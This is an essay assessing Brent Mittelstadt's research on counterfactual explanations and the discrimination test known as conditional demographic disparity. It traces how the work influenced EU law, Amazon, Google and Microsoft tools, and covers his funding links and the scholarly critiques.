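# Brent Mittelstadt's influence on AI ethics and governance, and his critics

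## Who Mittelstadt is and how his influence can be judged

Brent Mittelstadt is Professor of Data Ethics and Policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology. Much of his work concerns decisions that software makes, or helps to make, about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. This software often uses machine learning, which derives rules from past cases, and even its developers may struggle to explain why a given applicant was rejected. Mittelstadt and his colleagues proposed a way to explain these decisions to the people they affect and a way to test them for discrimination. He also argued, in work he wrote alone, that the ethical principles companies and governments were publishing could not by themselves make AI ethical.

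Mittelstadt told the University of Oxford that he came to technology through philosophy and medical ethics. He also holds a post at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, whose *Prof. Brent Mittelstadt* profile lists him as co-principal investigator of a research group on norm-setting and decision-making, and as leader of a project on the ethics and governance of innovation. It is uncertain whether he is still Director of Research in Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute and the University of Oxford's *Professor Brent Mittelstadt* profile give him that title, but the AI Speakers Agency's *Brent Mittelstadt* listing describes him as a former Director of Research. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2025), its leadership posts usually last three years, and a new director and deputy were due to start in January 2026. The Oxford profiles may be out of date.

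Mittelstadt has repeatedly written with Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell. Wachter is a lawyer who studied in Vienna and Oxford, according to re:publica's *Sandra Wachter* speaker biography. By 2025 she was recruiting for the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, in posts that Russell (2025) shared, while Mittelstadt and Russell remained in Oxford. Russell works on machine learning and computer vision. He worked at the University of Surrey, the Alan Turing Institute and Amazon Web Services before joining the Oxford institute, according to its *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy* page.

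A counterfactual explanation tells a person how their data would have had to differ for them to get a different decision. For example, a bank that refused a loan to someone earning £30,000 might tell them that it would have accepted them at £45,000. The bank need not reveal how its model works.

Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is a statistical test for discrimination. It is based on a group's share of the rejected people minus its share of the accepted people. If women are 60% of the people a lender rejects and 40% of those it accepts, the disparity is 20 percentage points. CDD calculates this disparity within subgroups, such as the departments of a university, and averages the results, weighted by subgroup size.

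In his argument about principles, Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, where a few high-level principles guide practice. He argued that AI development lacks the conditions that make those principles work in medicine, such as a profession with common aims and effective ways to hold its members to account.

Only the last of these is his alone. The Weizenbaum Institute's publication list has Wachter as first author of the 2017 paper on the right to explanation (with the philosopher Luciano Floridi as third author), the 2018 paper on counterfactual explanations, and the two 2021 papers on fairness and discrimination law. Mittelstadt is first author of *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) and a 2024 critique of fairness methods in machine learning, and sole author of *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Author order is a rough guide to who did what, particularly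 across three disciplines with different conventions, but it rules out treating the work on explanation and discrimination as Mittelstadt's with some help from others. He told Amazon Science, in *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability software*, that the group began by asking how to explain an automated decision in a way that is ethically desirable, legally compliant and technically feasible, and each of the three authors supplied one of those parts.

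### The law behind the proposals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation permits. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

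Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision, but Recital 71 does. Recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rights themselves. A refused borrower therefore has a clear claim to some information about how the lender's system works, but it is much less clear that they can demand to know why their application was refused. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions, and other legal scholars disagreed.

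The same lender must also comply with discrimination law, which covers both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, where more women than men work part-time, a lender that rejected all part-time workers would apply the same rule to everyone but refuse more women. Machine learning can lead to complaints of indirect discrimination because a developer can delete sex from the data and still end up with a model that disadvantages women through its use of working hours, job titles or shopping habits.

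A discrimination case proceeds in two steps. The claimant first makes a prima facie case by presenting facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and often relies on statistics to do so. The burden then passes to the defendant, who in a case of indirect discrimination can still win by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means to it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell meant CDD for the claimant's step. A large disparity can shift the burden to a lender, but it cannot establish whether the lender's rule is justified.

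### Four grades of influence

Universities and companies use the word "impact" for very different events. A footnote counts, and so does a change in who gets a loan. It helps to keep four grades apart:

1. Other people cite the work. A regulator may list it as further reading, and a scholar may cite it only to reject it.
2. A product's documentation names the work. The company acknowledges a debt, though its software may do something rather different.
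3. The product computes what the work proposed. To establish this, someone has to compare the software's method with the one in the paper.
4. Decisions about people change as a result. A person gets the loan after all, or an agency drops a rule that a test has exposed.

The biggest gap is between the last two. A cloud company can offer a fairness test to every customer even if none of them runs it, and a customer who does run it may ignore the result. Influence can also be wrongly attributed at an earlier stage, because a company may develop much the same method without having read the paper.

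Oxford's own descriptions rarely make these distinctions. According to Mittelstadt's University of Oxford profile, his work features in products from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but the profile does not name the products. It also lists him as the recipient of a 2021 impact award, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Impact* page records as "Highly Commended". The *Impact* page does include a claim of the highest grade, that in 2024 an organisation called Algorithm Audit used CDD to uncover discrimination in Dutch education and a minister apologised. An apology is a much more significant outcome than a citation, but how much the test contributed to it depends on what else the investigators had found.

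### Oxford's case for its own impact

The fullest list of claimed adoptions is the University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, an impact case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. In this national exercise, panels score what British universities' research has achieved, including outside academia. Public funding depends partly on the scores, so Oxford had good reason to claim as much as it could defend.

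The university credits Wachter throughout the case study. Oxford submitted it under law, and the form asks for staff of the submitting unit, so hers is the only name on the staff list. Mittelstadt appears as a coauthor from philosophy. Oxford even presented *Explaining Explanations in AI*, on which he is first author, as a paper in which Wachter shows that few technical tools give good everyday explanations. The case study leaves out the principles paper. It is useful for tracing where the ideas went, but it gives almost no evidence of which authors had them.

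The University of Oxford reported that more than 30 reports by influential bodies had cited the work on the right to explanation. Its best policy example concerns the Article 29 Working Party, the body of European data protection authorities that issued guidance on the GDPR. The 2017 paper had warned that a company could escape the rules on fully automated decisions by adding a token human. The Working Party's 2018 guidelines required human oversight to be meaningful and included two papers by Mittelstadt's group in their reading list. The citation and the matching change in the guidance are good evidence that the work influenced regulators, though they don't prove that regulators would otherwise have left the gap open.

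Oxford's claim about the British Parliament is less well supported. The university says that Wachter testified to a House of Lords committee on 31 October 2017 and that the Lords "subsequently" submitted amendments calling for a right to explanation. But the list of amendments it cites dates from 24 October, a week before she spoke, so her testimony cannot have prompted them. The paper could have, since it was already out. The amendments did not become law.

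Among companies, Oxford named Google, whose What-If Tool lets developers inspect a model's decisions, and Amazon, which built CDD into its SageMaker Clarify software. It also said that IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and the drone insurer Flock had put counterfactual explanations into their products. It gave a named contact who could confirm the Vodafone claim, but its list of supporting sources contains nothing specific for IBM, Accenture or Flock. The university also wrote that the work was "now affecting millions of people in all sectors", but did not identify any decision the work had changed. On this evidence, the company adoptions reach the third grade at most, and several do not clearly reach it.

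### Money and company ties

Some of the adopters had other links to the group. Oxford's case study lists DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, among the funders of Wachter's research, alongside public bodies and charities. Williams (2019) had already reported in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, an investigation for the *New Statesman*, that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi received a Google grant after publishing their paper against the right to explanation. The institute told him that the money had paid for a workshop inside the company. DeepMind then funded a project on explainable and accountable algorithms, which began in January 2018. Wachter led the project, which also supported some of Mittelstadt's work.

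Williams's sharpest complaint was that two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability, published after the project began, did not acknowledge DeepMind. Other academics told him that authors would normally disclose such funding. The institute replied that outside money does not compromise its research, that it publishes the names of its corporate supporters, and that the pair had recently written papers which did acknowledge DeepMind, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. A university spokesperson added that Oxford publications always acknowledge the funding that supported them. This answers the complaint only if DeepMind's money did not support the two papers, and Williams quotes nobody from Oxford saying that it did not.

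The paper came before Google's funding, which counts against the crudest suspicion, that Google paid for its conclusion. An anonymous academic raised a subtler worry in *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021), suggesting that companies amplify "the criticism they can structurally live with". Counterfactual explanations fit that description well, since Oxford itself promoted them as a method that protects commercial interests. But such a method can still help the people companies refuse, and Wachter and Mittelstadt also proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would restrict what companies may conclude about people from their data. Victoria Nash, then the institute's director, told Clarke and colleagues that many of its staff and students were among the strongest critics of technology firms.

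Mittelstadt's current declaration at the Oxford Internet Institute covers five years of funding and lists neither Google nor DeepMind, though the DeepMind project may be too old to be included. He still has a personal link to the company through William Hawkins, his coauthor on several papers since 2023, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *William Hawkins* profile.

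Russell's job at Amazon matters more for judging the adoption of CDD. Amazon launched Clarify in December 2020, as its paper *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) confirms, and the institute announced Amazon's adoption of CDD on 19 December 2020. The first firm evidence that Russell worked at Amazon is a draft of *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which gives his affiliation as Amazon Web Services and has footnotes dated as late as 29 January 2021. He may have started earlier, and a job offer usually comes some months before the job begins, so an overlap with the development of Clarify is possible.

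Amazon has given its own account of how it adopted the test. Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who worked on the Clarify team, told Amazon Science that he came across the paper while reviewing the literature and saw its value at once. The article gives Russell no role in this, though it describes him as "now" an Amazon scientist. The institute's press release of April 2021, *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software*, listed his posts at Oxford and the Turing Institute but left out Amazon, which his own paper had named as his employer months earlier. He returned to Oxford in September 2023 to a post funded by the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, according to the institute's notice *Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy appointed* (2023).

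Most likely, Amazon chose the test on its merits, and Russell's move was unrelated or even a result of the company's interest in the work. Without his start date, though, nobody can rule out that his move led Amazon to choose the test. Amazon did adopt it, and anyone can check the formula, but the adoption is weaker evidence of the paper's influence on outsiders than it would be if none of its authors had gone to work there.

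## Explaining an automated decision to the person affected

A lender that uses a machine learning model needs to know whether the law obliges it to explain a refusal, and what it could tell the applicant if nobody can describe the model in plain words. Mittelstadt and his coauthors addressed both questions in 2017. They argued that EU law did not require an explanation, a position the EU's highest court has since rejected. Their proposal for what to tell applicants, the counterfactual explanation, has been better received.

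### The dispute over the GDPR

In their 2017 paper against a right to explanation, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read Article 15's "meaningful information about the logic involved" to mean a general description of the system. On that reading, someone refused a loan could learn that the lender looks at income and past debts, but not which of the two counted against them.

Two replies appeared in the same journal that year. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a right to "legibility", meaning that people must be able to understand how a system uses their data.

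Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defended the narrow reading in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which a law journal published in 2018. The disputed phrase also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which oblige a company to inform people around the time it obtains their data. They argued that the phrase can hardly mean the reasons for a decision, since there is usually no decision to explain at that point. Legislators had also dropped wording that would have tied these duties to inform to the whole article on automated decisions, including the right to contest them, and they took the omission as deliberate.

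Official guidance did not settle the matter. Wachter and colleagues quoted the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines as requiring information about consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan cited the same guidelines as requiring, at a minimum, explanations of specific decisions.

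### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The case that decided the question began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the score the agency sent her suggested very good credit, and it told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

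In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice sided with the critics of Wachter and colleagues on the central legal point. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it produced about them. The Court agreed with Wachter and colleagues that Articles 13, 14 and 15 should be read together, but it gave more weight to the purpose of the information. People cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand, so the main purpose is to let them contest it. Wachter and colleagues had found no link in the text between the information and the ability to contest a decision.

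The ruling gave more support to their practical proposal. The judges said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For credit profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although the judges did not require it. They also ruled out a blanket exemption for trade secrets. A company that wants to protect one must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

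Neither the judgment nor the opinion that preceded it shows that that suggestion came from Mittelstadt's group. The Court of Justice cites no scholars. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General who advised the judges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, lists Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi in a footnote with eight other publications on the debate. For his reading of "meaningful information" he cites Selbst and Powles, and Malgieri and Comandé. He never cites the counterfactual paper, and he does not propose telling people how different data would have changed the result. His nearest suggestion is to show them anonymised examples of similar cases. The idea may have reached the judges from Oxford some other way, but the resemblance alone cannot establish that.

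The EU's AI Act is now relevant as well as the GDPR, because its Article 86 contains a right to clear and meaningful explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that this right can cover a refused loan applicant in certain circumstances.

### How the method finds an explanation

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that people can do all three without seeing inside the model, and that companies should therefore give counterfactuals to anyone who asks, whether the decision was good or bad for the person and whether or not a human took part in it.

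Finding a counterfactual is a search. When developers train a model, they adjust its internal weights until its outputs fit past cases. To explain a decision, they freeze the weights and adjust the person's data instead. For a person with data x and a desired output y′, the program looks for altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data. The first term is large when that output is far from the target. The second is the distance function, which is large when the altered data are far from the person's real data. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The program finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. This kind of search can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so the authors ran it from several random starting points and kept the best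 result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

Much depends on the distance function, because it decides whether £5,000 more income is a smaller change than another year in the same job. The authors recommended this one:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature, such as income, the formula divides the size of the change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and two years for time in a job, a £5,000 raise and one more year in the job each count as 0.5. The formula adds up these scaled changes without squaring them, which tends to leave most features unchanged and so keeps the explanation short.

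"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" uses data on American law students to show how much the choice of distance measure matters. A small neural network, with 941 weights, was trained to predict first-year results from race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. It gave a below-average prediction for one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. The paper then searched for the closest values that would have made the prediction average. With an ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the search returned a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, although American grade averages normally stop at about 4. With the recommended distance, it left the grade average unchanged and returned a test score of 34.9.

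Under the squared distance, the impossible answer is closer to the student's real record than the sensible one, at about 38 units (5.7² + 2.3²) compared with about 276 (16.6²). Grades vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so an absurd change in grades counts as small unless the formula adjusts for the range.

In the same experiment, the search returned a higher test score and a change of race to white for both black students in the example, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. The search left race unchanged for the three white students, though the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual can expose the use of a protected attribute but cannot rule it out. They thought large-scale statistics were a better way to find systematic bias, and later proposed CDD for that purpose.

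They also said that counterfactuals would not reliably explain decisions about images without further research. A search nearly identical to the one for counterfactuals produces adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to change the model's answer.

### What Google and Microsoft built

Google's What-If Tool finds counterfactuals differently. Wexler (2018) announced it in *The What-If Tool*, describing a button that finds the most similar person already in the dataset for whom the model gives a different result. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, credited the term "counterfactual examples" to the Oxford paper. Their default distance also adds up differences between features, but divides them by the standard deviation instead of the MAD.

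Using real records avoids values that nobody in the data has, such as a grade average of 8.4. But a lender could not simply show a refused applicant another customer's file, and the nearest real person may differ in many ways at once. The tool is better suited to developers. Wexler and colleagues had hoped to reach journalists and activists too, but users needed a trained model and a dataset, so the audience was more technical. In one of their case studies, MIT students used the tool on a model of Boston police stops. For many of the people stopped, the nearest case with the opposite outcome differed only in the date, the time and the officer involved, and the students had not planned to look closely at officers.

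Microsoft's DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) is much closer to the original proposal. According to Microsoft's *Open-source library provides explanation for machine learning through diverse counterfactuals*, it computes several new data points at once, balancing how close they are to the person's real data against how much they differ from one another. Users can also fix some features and mark others as harder to change. The announcement does not name the Oxford authors, but Barocas and colleagues list the research paper behind DiCE among those that followed the Oxford paper's MAD-weighted distance. This makes DiCE better evidence of influence than the What-If Tool, even though Google gave the authors more explicit credit.

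The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, included counterfactual explanations in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, published with the Alan Turing Institute. All three authors had listed the Turing Institute as an affiliation on their paper, so the guidance did not adopt the idea wholly independently of them. Oxford's impact case study provides too little evidence to confirm what the products of IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and Flock compute.

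### What the explanation leaves to the lender

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan made the most detailed case against relying on counterfactual explanations. They argued that these explanations help people only under four assumptions, which lenders rarely justify.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs $5,000 more income might take a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment, and the model may then refuse them again. If they wait for a raise instead, their income and length of employment both increase, so a smaller raise may be enough. Wachter and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem. Their method uses no causal model and treats features as independent, and they warned that a career change could upset a prediction about income. They argued that causal models are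 hard to build and explain, and that people checking their records for errors do not need one. This defence is good when someone wants to contest a decision, but weaker when they want advice. In one of their examples, a woman learns what her diabetes risk score would be if her insulin level were 154.3, but she cannot simply choose her insulin level.

Lenders must also assume that they can work out from the training data which changes are comparable. Barocas and colleagues imagined one lender whose data make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data put it at $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant, which differs from person to person. The Oxford authors had called their distance measure only "a sensible first choice" and left its refinement to later research. DiCE partly addresses the problem by letting users specify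 which changes are harder, but somebody still has to know the applicant's circumstances.

Explanations also leave out a loan's connection to the rest of a person's life. Someone might stay in a job to lengthen their employment record and so miss a job with better health insurance. Wachter and colleagues mentioned a person's capabilities as one consideration in choosing an explanation, but their paper offers no way to resolve such conflicts.

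The last assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to yes-or-no outcomes. Lenders retrain their models, so advice can become outdated before the applicant has followed it. The Oxford authors suggested that companies could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period. Barocas and colleagues describe this as an argument that the law should treat the explanation as a promise, but the Oxford proposal was weaker than that.

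In a monotonic model, going further in the recommended direction never hurts. In a Google demonstration of a model without this property, a neural network predicted a low income for a person with capital gains of $3,411. Raising the gains to $20,000 reversed the prediction, yet the most similar person with a high predicted income had no capital gains at all. Yes-or-no outcomes also simplify real loans, which come at different interest rates. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to get a cheap one.

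The lender usually makes these choices. It could, for instance, describe the changes needed to get whichever interest rate earns it the most. A well-meaning lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to give good advice, and collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy.

One remedy is to offer applicants several explanations and let them choose, as Wachter and colleagues had recommended from the start. Russell published a method for finding diverse explanations in 2019. Barocas and colleagues objected that enough explanations would allow an outsider to reconstruct the model, so companies would be unlikely to provide them. Wachter and colleagues had seen the same limit, since they expected counterfactuals to protect trade secrets only if companies could restrict their number. Barocas and colleagues did not want to abandon the method. They wanted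 lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggested a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling now gives applicants some help, because a company can no longer refuse to explain a decision merely by invoking a trade secret.

### Simpler models and unreliable explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, questioned whether lenders should use black boxes at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she called for interpretable models wherever a decision has serious consequences. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow directly, like a short list of rules. Rudin argued that an explanation that only approximates a black box will sometimes be wrong. She also argued that simple models often predict about as well as black boxes on data such as credit records.

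Wachter and colleagues had made a similar complaint about approximations, showing in an appendix that a simplified model of the same decision can suggest either that a score rises or that it falls, depending on how wide a range of cases the model covers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, treated simplified models as useful for trained professionals but needlessly difficult for other people. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it is an exact statement about the real model, so anyone who enters the altered data will get the stated result.

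That does not answer the rest of Rudin's argument, that a lender has little reason to use a model that needs a separate explanation if a simple one predicts equally well. Wachter and colleagues objected that a legal duty to explain a model's logic to laypeople could prohibit many standard methods. But losing those methods matters only where they perform better than simple models.

A counterfactual is exact about only one point, and Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). They trained models whose counterfactuals appeared to require equally large changes from different groups. When the starting data was altered slightly, however, the search found much smaller changes for one group. A dishonest lender could use such a model to favour some applicants and still satisfy an auditor. Wachter and colleagues had proposed letting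 outside auditors compute counterfactuals themselves, but this would not be enough against a model designed to pass that check.

An honest lender's explanation can mislead too, as Günther and colleagues show with an imaginary applicant. She is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and the bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, naturally assuming that a larger balance would also be acceptable and that turning 34 will make no difference. With a complex model, either assumption may be false, and she cannot tell from the explanation.

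Their remedy is an "explanation card", which states how far the advice holds. In their example, based on German credit data, the bank tells an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that any larger amount would also work, provided the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the decision. This improves directly on the 2017 proposal. But a card reveals more of the model than a bare counterfactual does, which brings back the worry about trade secrets. The applicant also still has to trust the lender to fill it in correctly.

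### A test with users

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested a related idea, that people learn more from a range of values than from a single one. They randomly assigned 236 people to four groups and asked them to estimate house prices with the help of an AI prediction. One group got no explanation, another got importance scores for each feature, a third got ordinary counterfactuals, and the last got counterfactuals with ranges.

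The group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation, but the group with ordinary counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079). When participants later had to predict the AI's estimate without seeing it, no group did significantly better than another. People who had seen ranges were more willing to let the AI make the estimate, but only when they had full information about the house.

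Röber and colleagues go too far when they claim in their abstract the "superiority" of ranges over the other explanations. They found no significant difference between the types of explanation, and the estimated effects of ranges and single values were fairly close (−0.164 and −0.123, where a lower number means smaller errors). Earlier experiments with ordinary counterfactuals had also produced mixed results. The participants were guessing house prices and had not been refused anything, so the study does not show whether a counterfactual helps a rejected applicant contest the decision or get the loan next time.

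## Testing a decision system for discrimination

A counterfactual explains one decision, but indirect discrimination can be detected only by looking at many. Mittelstadt and his coauthors therefore also looked for a statistic that could test a whole system. They argued that a court can't determine whether discrimination has occurred from a statistic alone, but they recommended one that could help it decide.

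### What a court needs from a statistic

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2020 that EU law sets no score a system must reach to be legal. Judges decide case by case whom a rule affects, which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and how large a disparity the law allows. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* calls this "contextual equality" and argues for keeping it, because a developer who fixed a threshold in code would be making a political choice that belongs to courts and legislators.

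It is hard to tell from statistics whether a rule discriminates, as the Court of Justice's *Seymour-Smith* case shows. Employees needed two years in a job before they could claim compensation for dismissal, and 77.4% of men but only 68.9% of women met the requirement. The Court thought these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023), the Court has never used statistics consistently.

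Judges have often decided discrimination cases without statistics because the discrimination was fairly obvious. Everyone knew, for example, that a rule against part-time workers would mostly affect women. Few people have a similar sense of what browsing history reveals about someone's sex or ethnicity, and an applicant whom software filters out may never learn that it favoured somebody else. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted companies to routinely produce the same basic statistics, both to spot possible discrimination early and to give both sides evidence they could use in court.

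They found two tests in the case law. Under the first, which they call negative dominance, a protected group must make up most of the people who lose out and a minority of those who benefit. This works fairly well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. If a company with 100 white and 10 black employees disadvantages all 10 black employees, it can pass the test by also disadvantaging 10 white employees, because black employees are then no longer a majority of the losers. The second test, demographic disparity, avoids this loophole by comparing the group's share of the losers with its share of the winners. It also fits what they call the Court's "gold standard" of comparing both sides.

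### The formula and a worked example

For a protected group, demographic disparity (DD) is:

DD = D − A

D is the group's share of the rejected people and A is its share of the accepted people. A positive result means that the group is overrepresented among the rejected. CDD is the weighted average of the subgroups' disparities:

CDD = (n₁DD₁ + n₂DD₂ + …) / n

Here n₁ is the number of people in the first subgroup, and n is the total. Take a university with two departments and 240 applicants:

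| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of accepted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Department B | 4 of 20 | 20 of 100 | 83% | 83% | 0 |
| Whole university | 64 of 120 | 32 of 120 | 61% | 33% | 0.28 |

Department A accepts 60% of both sexes and department B accepts 20% of both, so the disparity within each department is zero, and so is CDD. Women are still accepted much less often than men overall, because most of them applied to department B. Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox.

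Whether the university has a case to answer depends on whether department is a legitimate factor to condition on, which can't be settled by arithmetic. If applicants chose freely and the departments have good reasons for their different standards, zero is the fairer figure. If the university steered women towards department B, or gave it few places because women tend to study its subject, conditioning on department would hide the discrimination the court is looking for. A lender could likewise make a disparity disappear by conditioning on part-time work. Wachter and colleagues left both the choice of factors and the threshold to the courts.

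The choice also affects who has to prove what. Weerts and colleagues trace such conditional measures to the idea of objective justification, which the defendant normally has to establish. If a court looked only at CDD conditioned on department, a claimant could lose at the first step, before the university had to defend how it divides its places among departments. A court can avoid this by also asking for the unconditional disparity.

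### Two versions of the same measure

Wachter and colleagues tried the measure on famous admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley. Across six departments, women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones, a disparity of 0.14. Conditioning on department changed these shares to 40% and 42%. The researchers reported the two conditioned shares alongside the matching shares for men, so that a judge would see four numbers.

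Amazon reports only one number. The formula above is the version in AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business. For Berkeley it gives −0.02, which is the paper's 40% minus its 42%. The calculation is equivalent, but the difference alone doesn't show the two percentages.

Disparities in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In two of the six Berkeley departments, women made up a larger share of rejected applicants than of accepted ones, by roughly 3 and 4 percentage points, although the average across departments slightly favoured women. The authors attributed such differences to chance and warned that searching every possible subgroup would raise false alarms, but they recommended testing a group separately if there was already good reason to suspect bias.

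The single number can also be misleadingly low when the group is small. Suppose a lender accepts half of its 990 majority applicants and rejects all 10 minority applicants. The minority makes up 2% of the rejected and none of the accepted, so the disparity is only 0.02. Wachter and colleagues had criticised negative dominance for giving minorities less protection, yet their own measure shrinks as the group gets smaller. Their four-number version at least shows that nobody from the minority got a loan.

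### From the paper to Amazon's software

In its press release on Amazon's adoption of CDD, the Oxford Internet Institute called it "a new method" that its academics had created. But "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" credits the measure to Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders, who published it in 2013, and notes that statisticians had used the underlying calculation for more than 45 years. The paper added the argument that CDD suits EU law, and the advice to report the size of a disparity instead of a pass or fail.

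Amazon clearly took the measure from the 2020 paper. AWS refers its users to the paper, repeats the Berkeley figures and recommends conditional demographic disparity (CDD) for exploring discrimination under EU and UK law. SageMaker Clarify's customers could therefore calculate roughly what the paper proposed, which puts this adoption in the third grade of influence.

But CDD did not become the "baseline" measure that "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposed. Even the Oxford press release described it as part of "a wider suite" of materials. Clarify's customers could ignore CDD and use the simpler measures it also offered, such as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates.

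Amazon has since closed Clarify to new customers, effective 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but Amazon plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises users to calculate the bias metrics themselves with ordinary data-analysis software. It describes the metrics as standard formulas and names four examples, none of which is CDD. Anyone can still use the published CDD formula, but a team that starts from those examples may never come across it. The main example of a real investigation that used CDD remains the one on Dutch education in 2024 that Oxford cites.

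### What a disparity can miss

In a paper subtitled "Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree", Weerts and colleagues agree with the Oxford group that no metric or threshold can establish that a system is legal, and they describe CDD as aligned with the Court's gold standard. They are more sceptical about how much any statistic will matter, because the Court rarely relies on statistics and often doesn't explain why it accepts or rejects a disparity.

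They illustrate this with *YS v NK*, a case about a cut to a type of large pension common in the 1990s. The cut affected more men than women, so demographic disparity would have identified men as the disadvantaged group. The Advocate General who advised the Court was unpersuaded, reasoning that men had more of these pensions because they earned more and held more of the senior jobs, so the cut did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes. How a disparity should be interpreted therefore depends on which group was already worse off.

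Claimants can sometimes make a prima facie case without such a number. A Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. In a 2022 interim judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience, together with published research on face recognition, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university.

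Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated this criticism, since they meant CDD only as a guide to further investigation. That answer is reasonable, but it means CDD is useful mainly when a claimant has little other evidence.

In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues show how much the conditioning factor can change the result. They trained models on three datasets, including one of American defendants, where the task was to predict who would be arrested again within two years. They scored each model from 0 (complete discrimination) to 1 (perfect fairness), once for all defendants together and once with CDD, conditioned on previous convictions.

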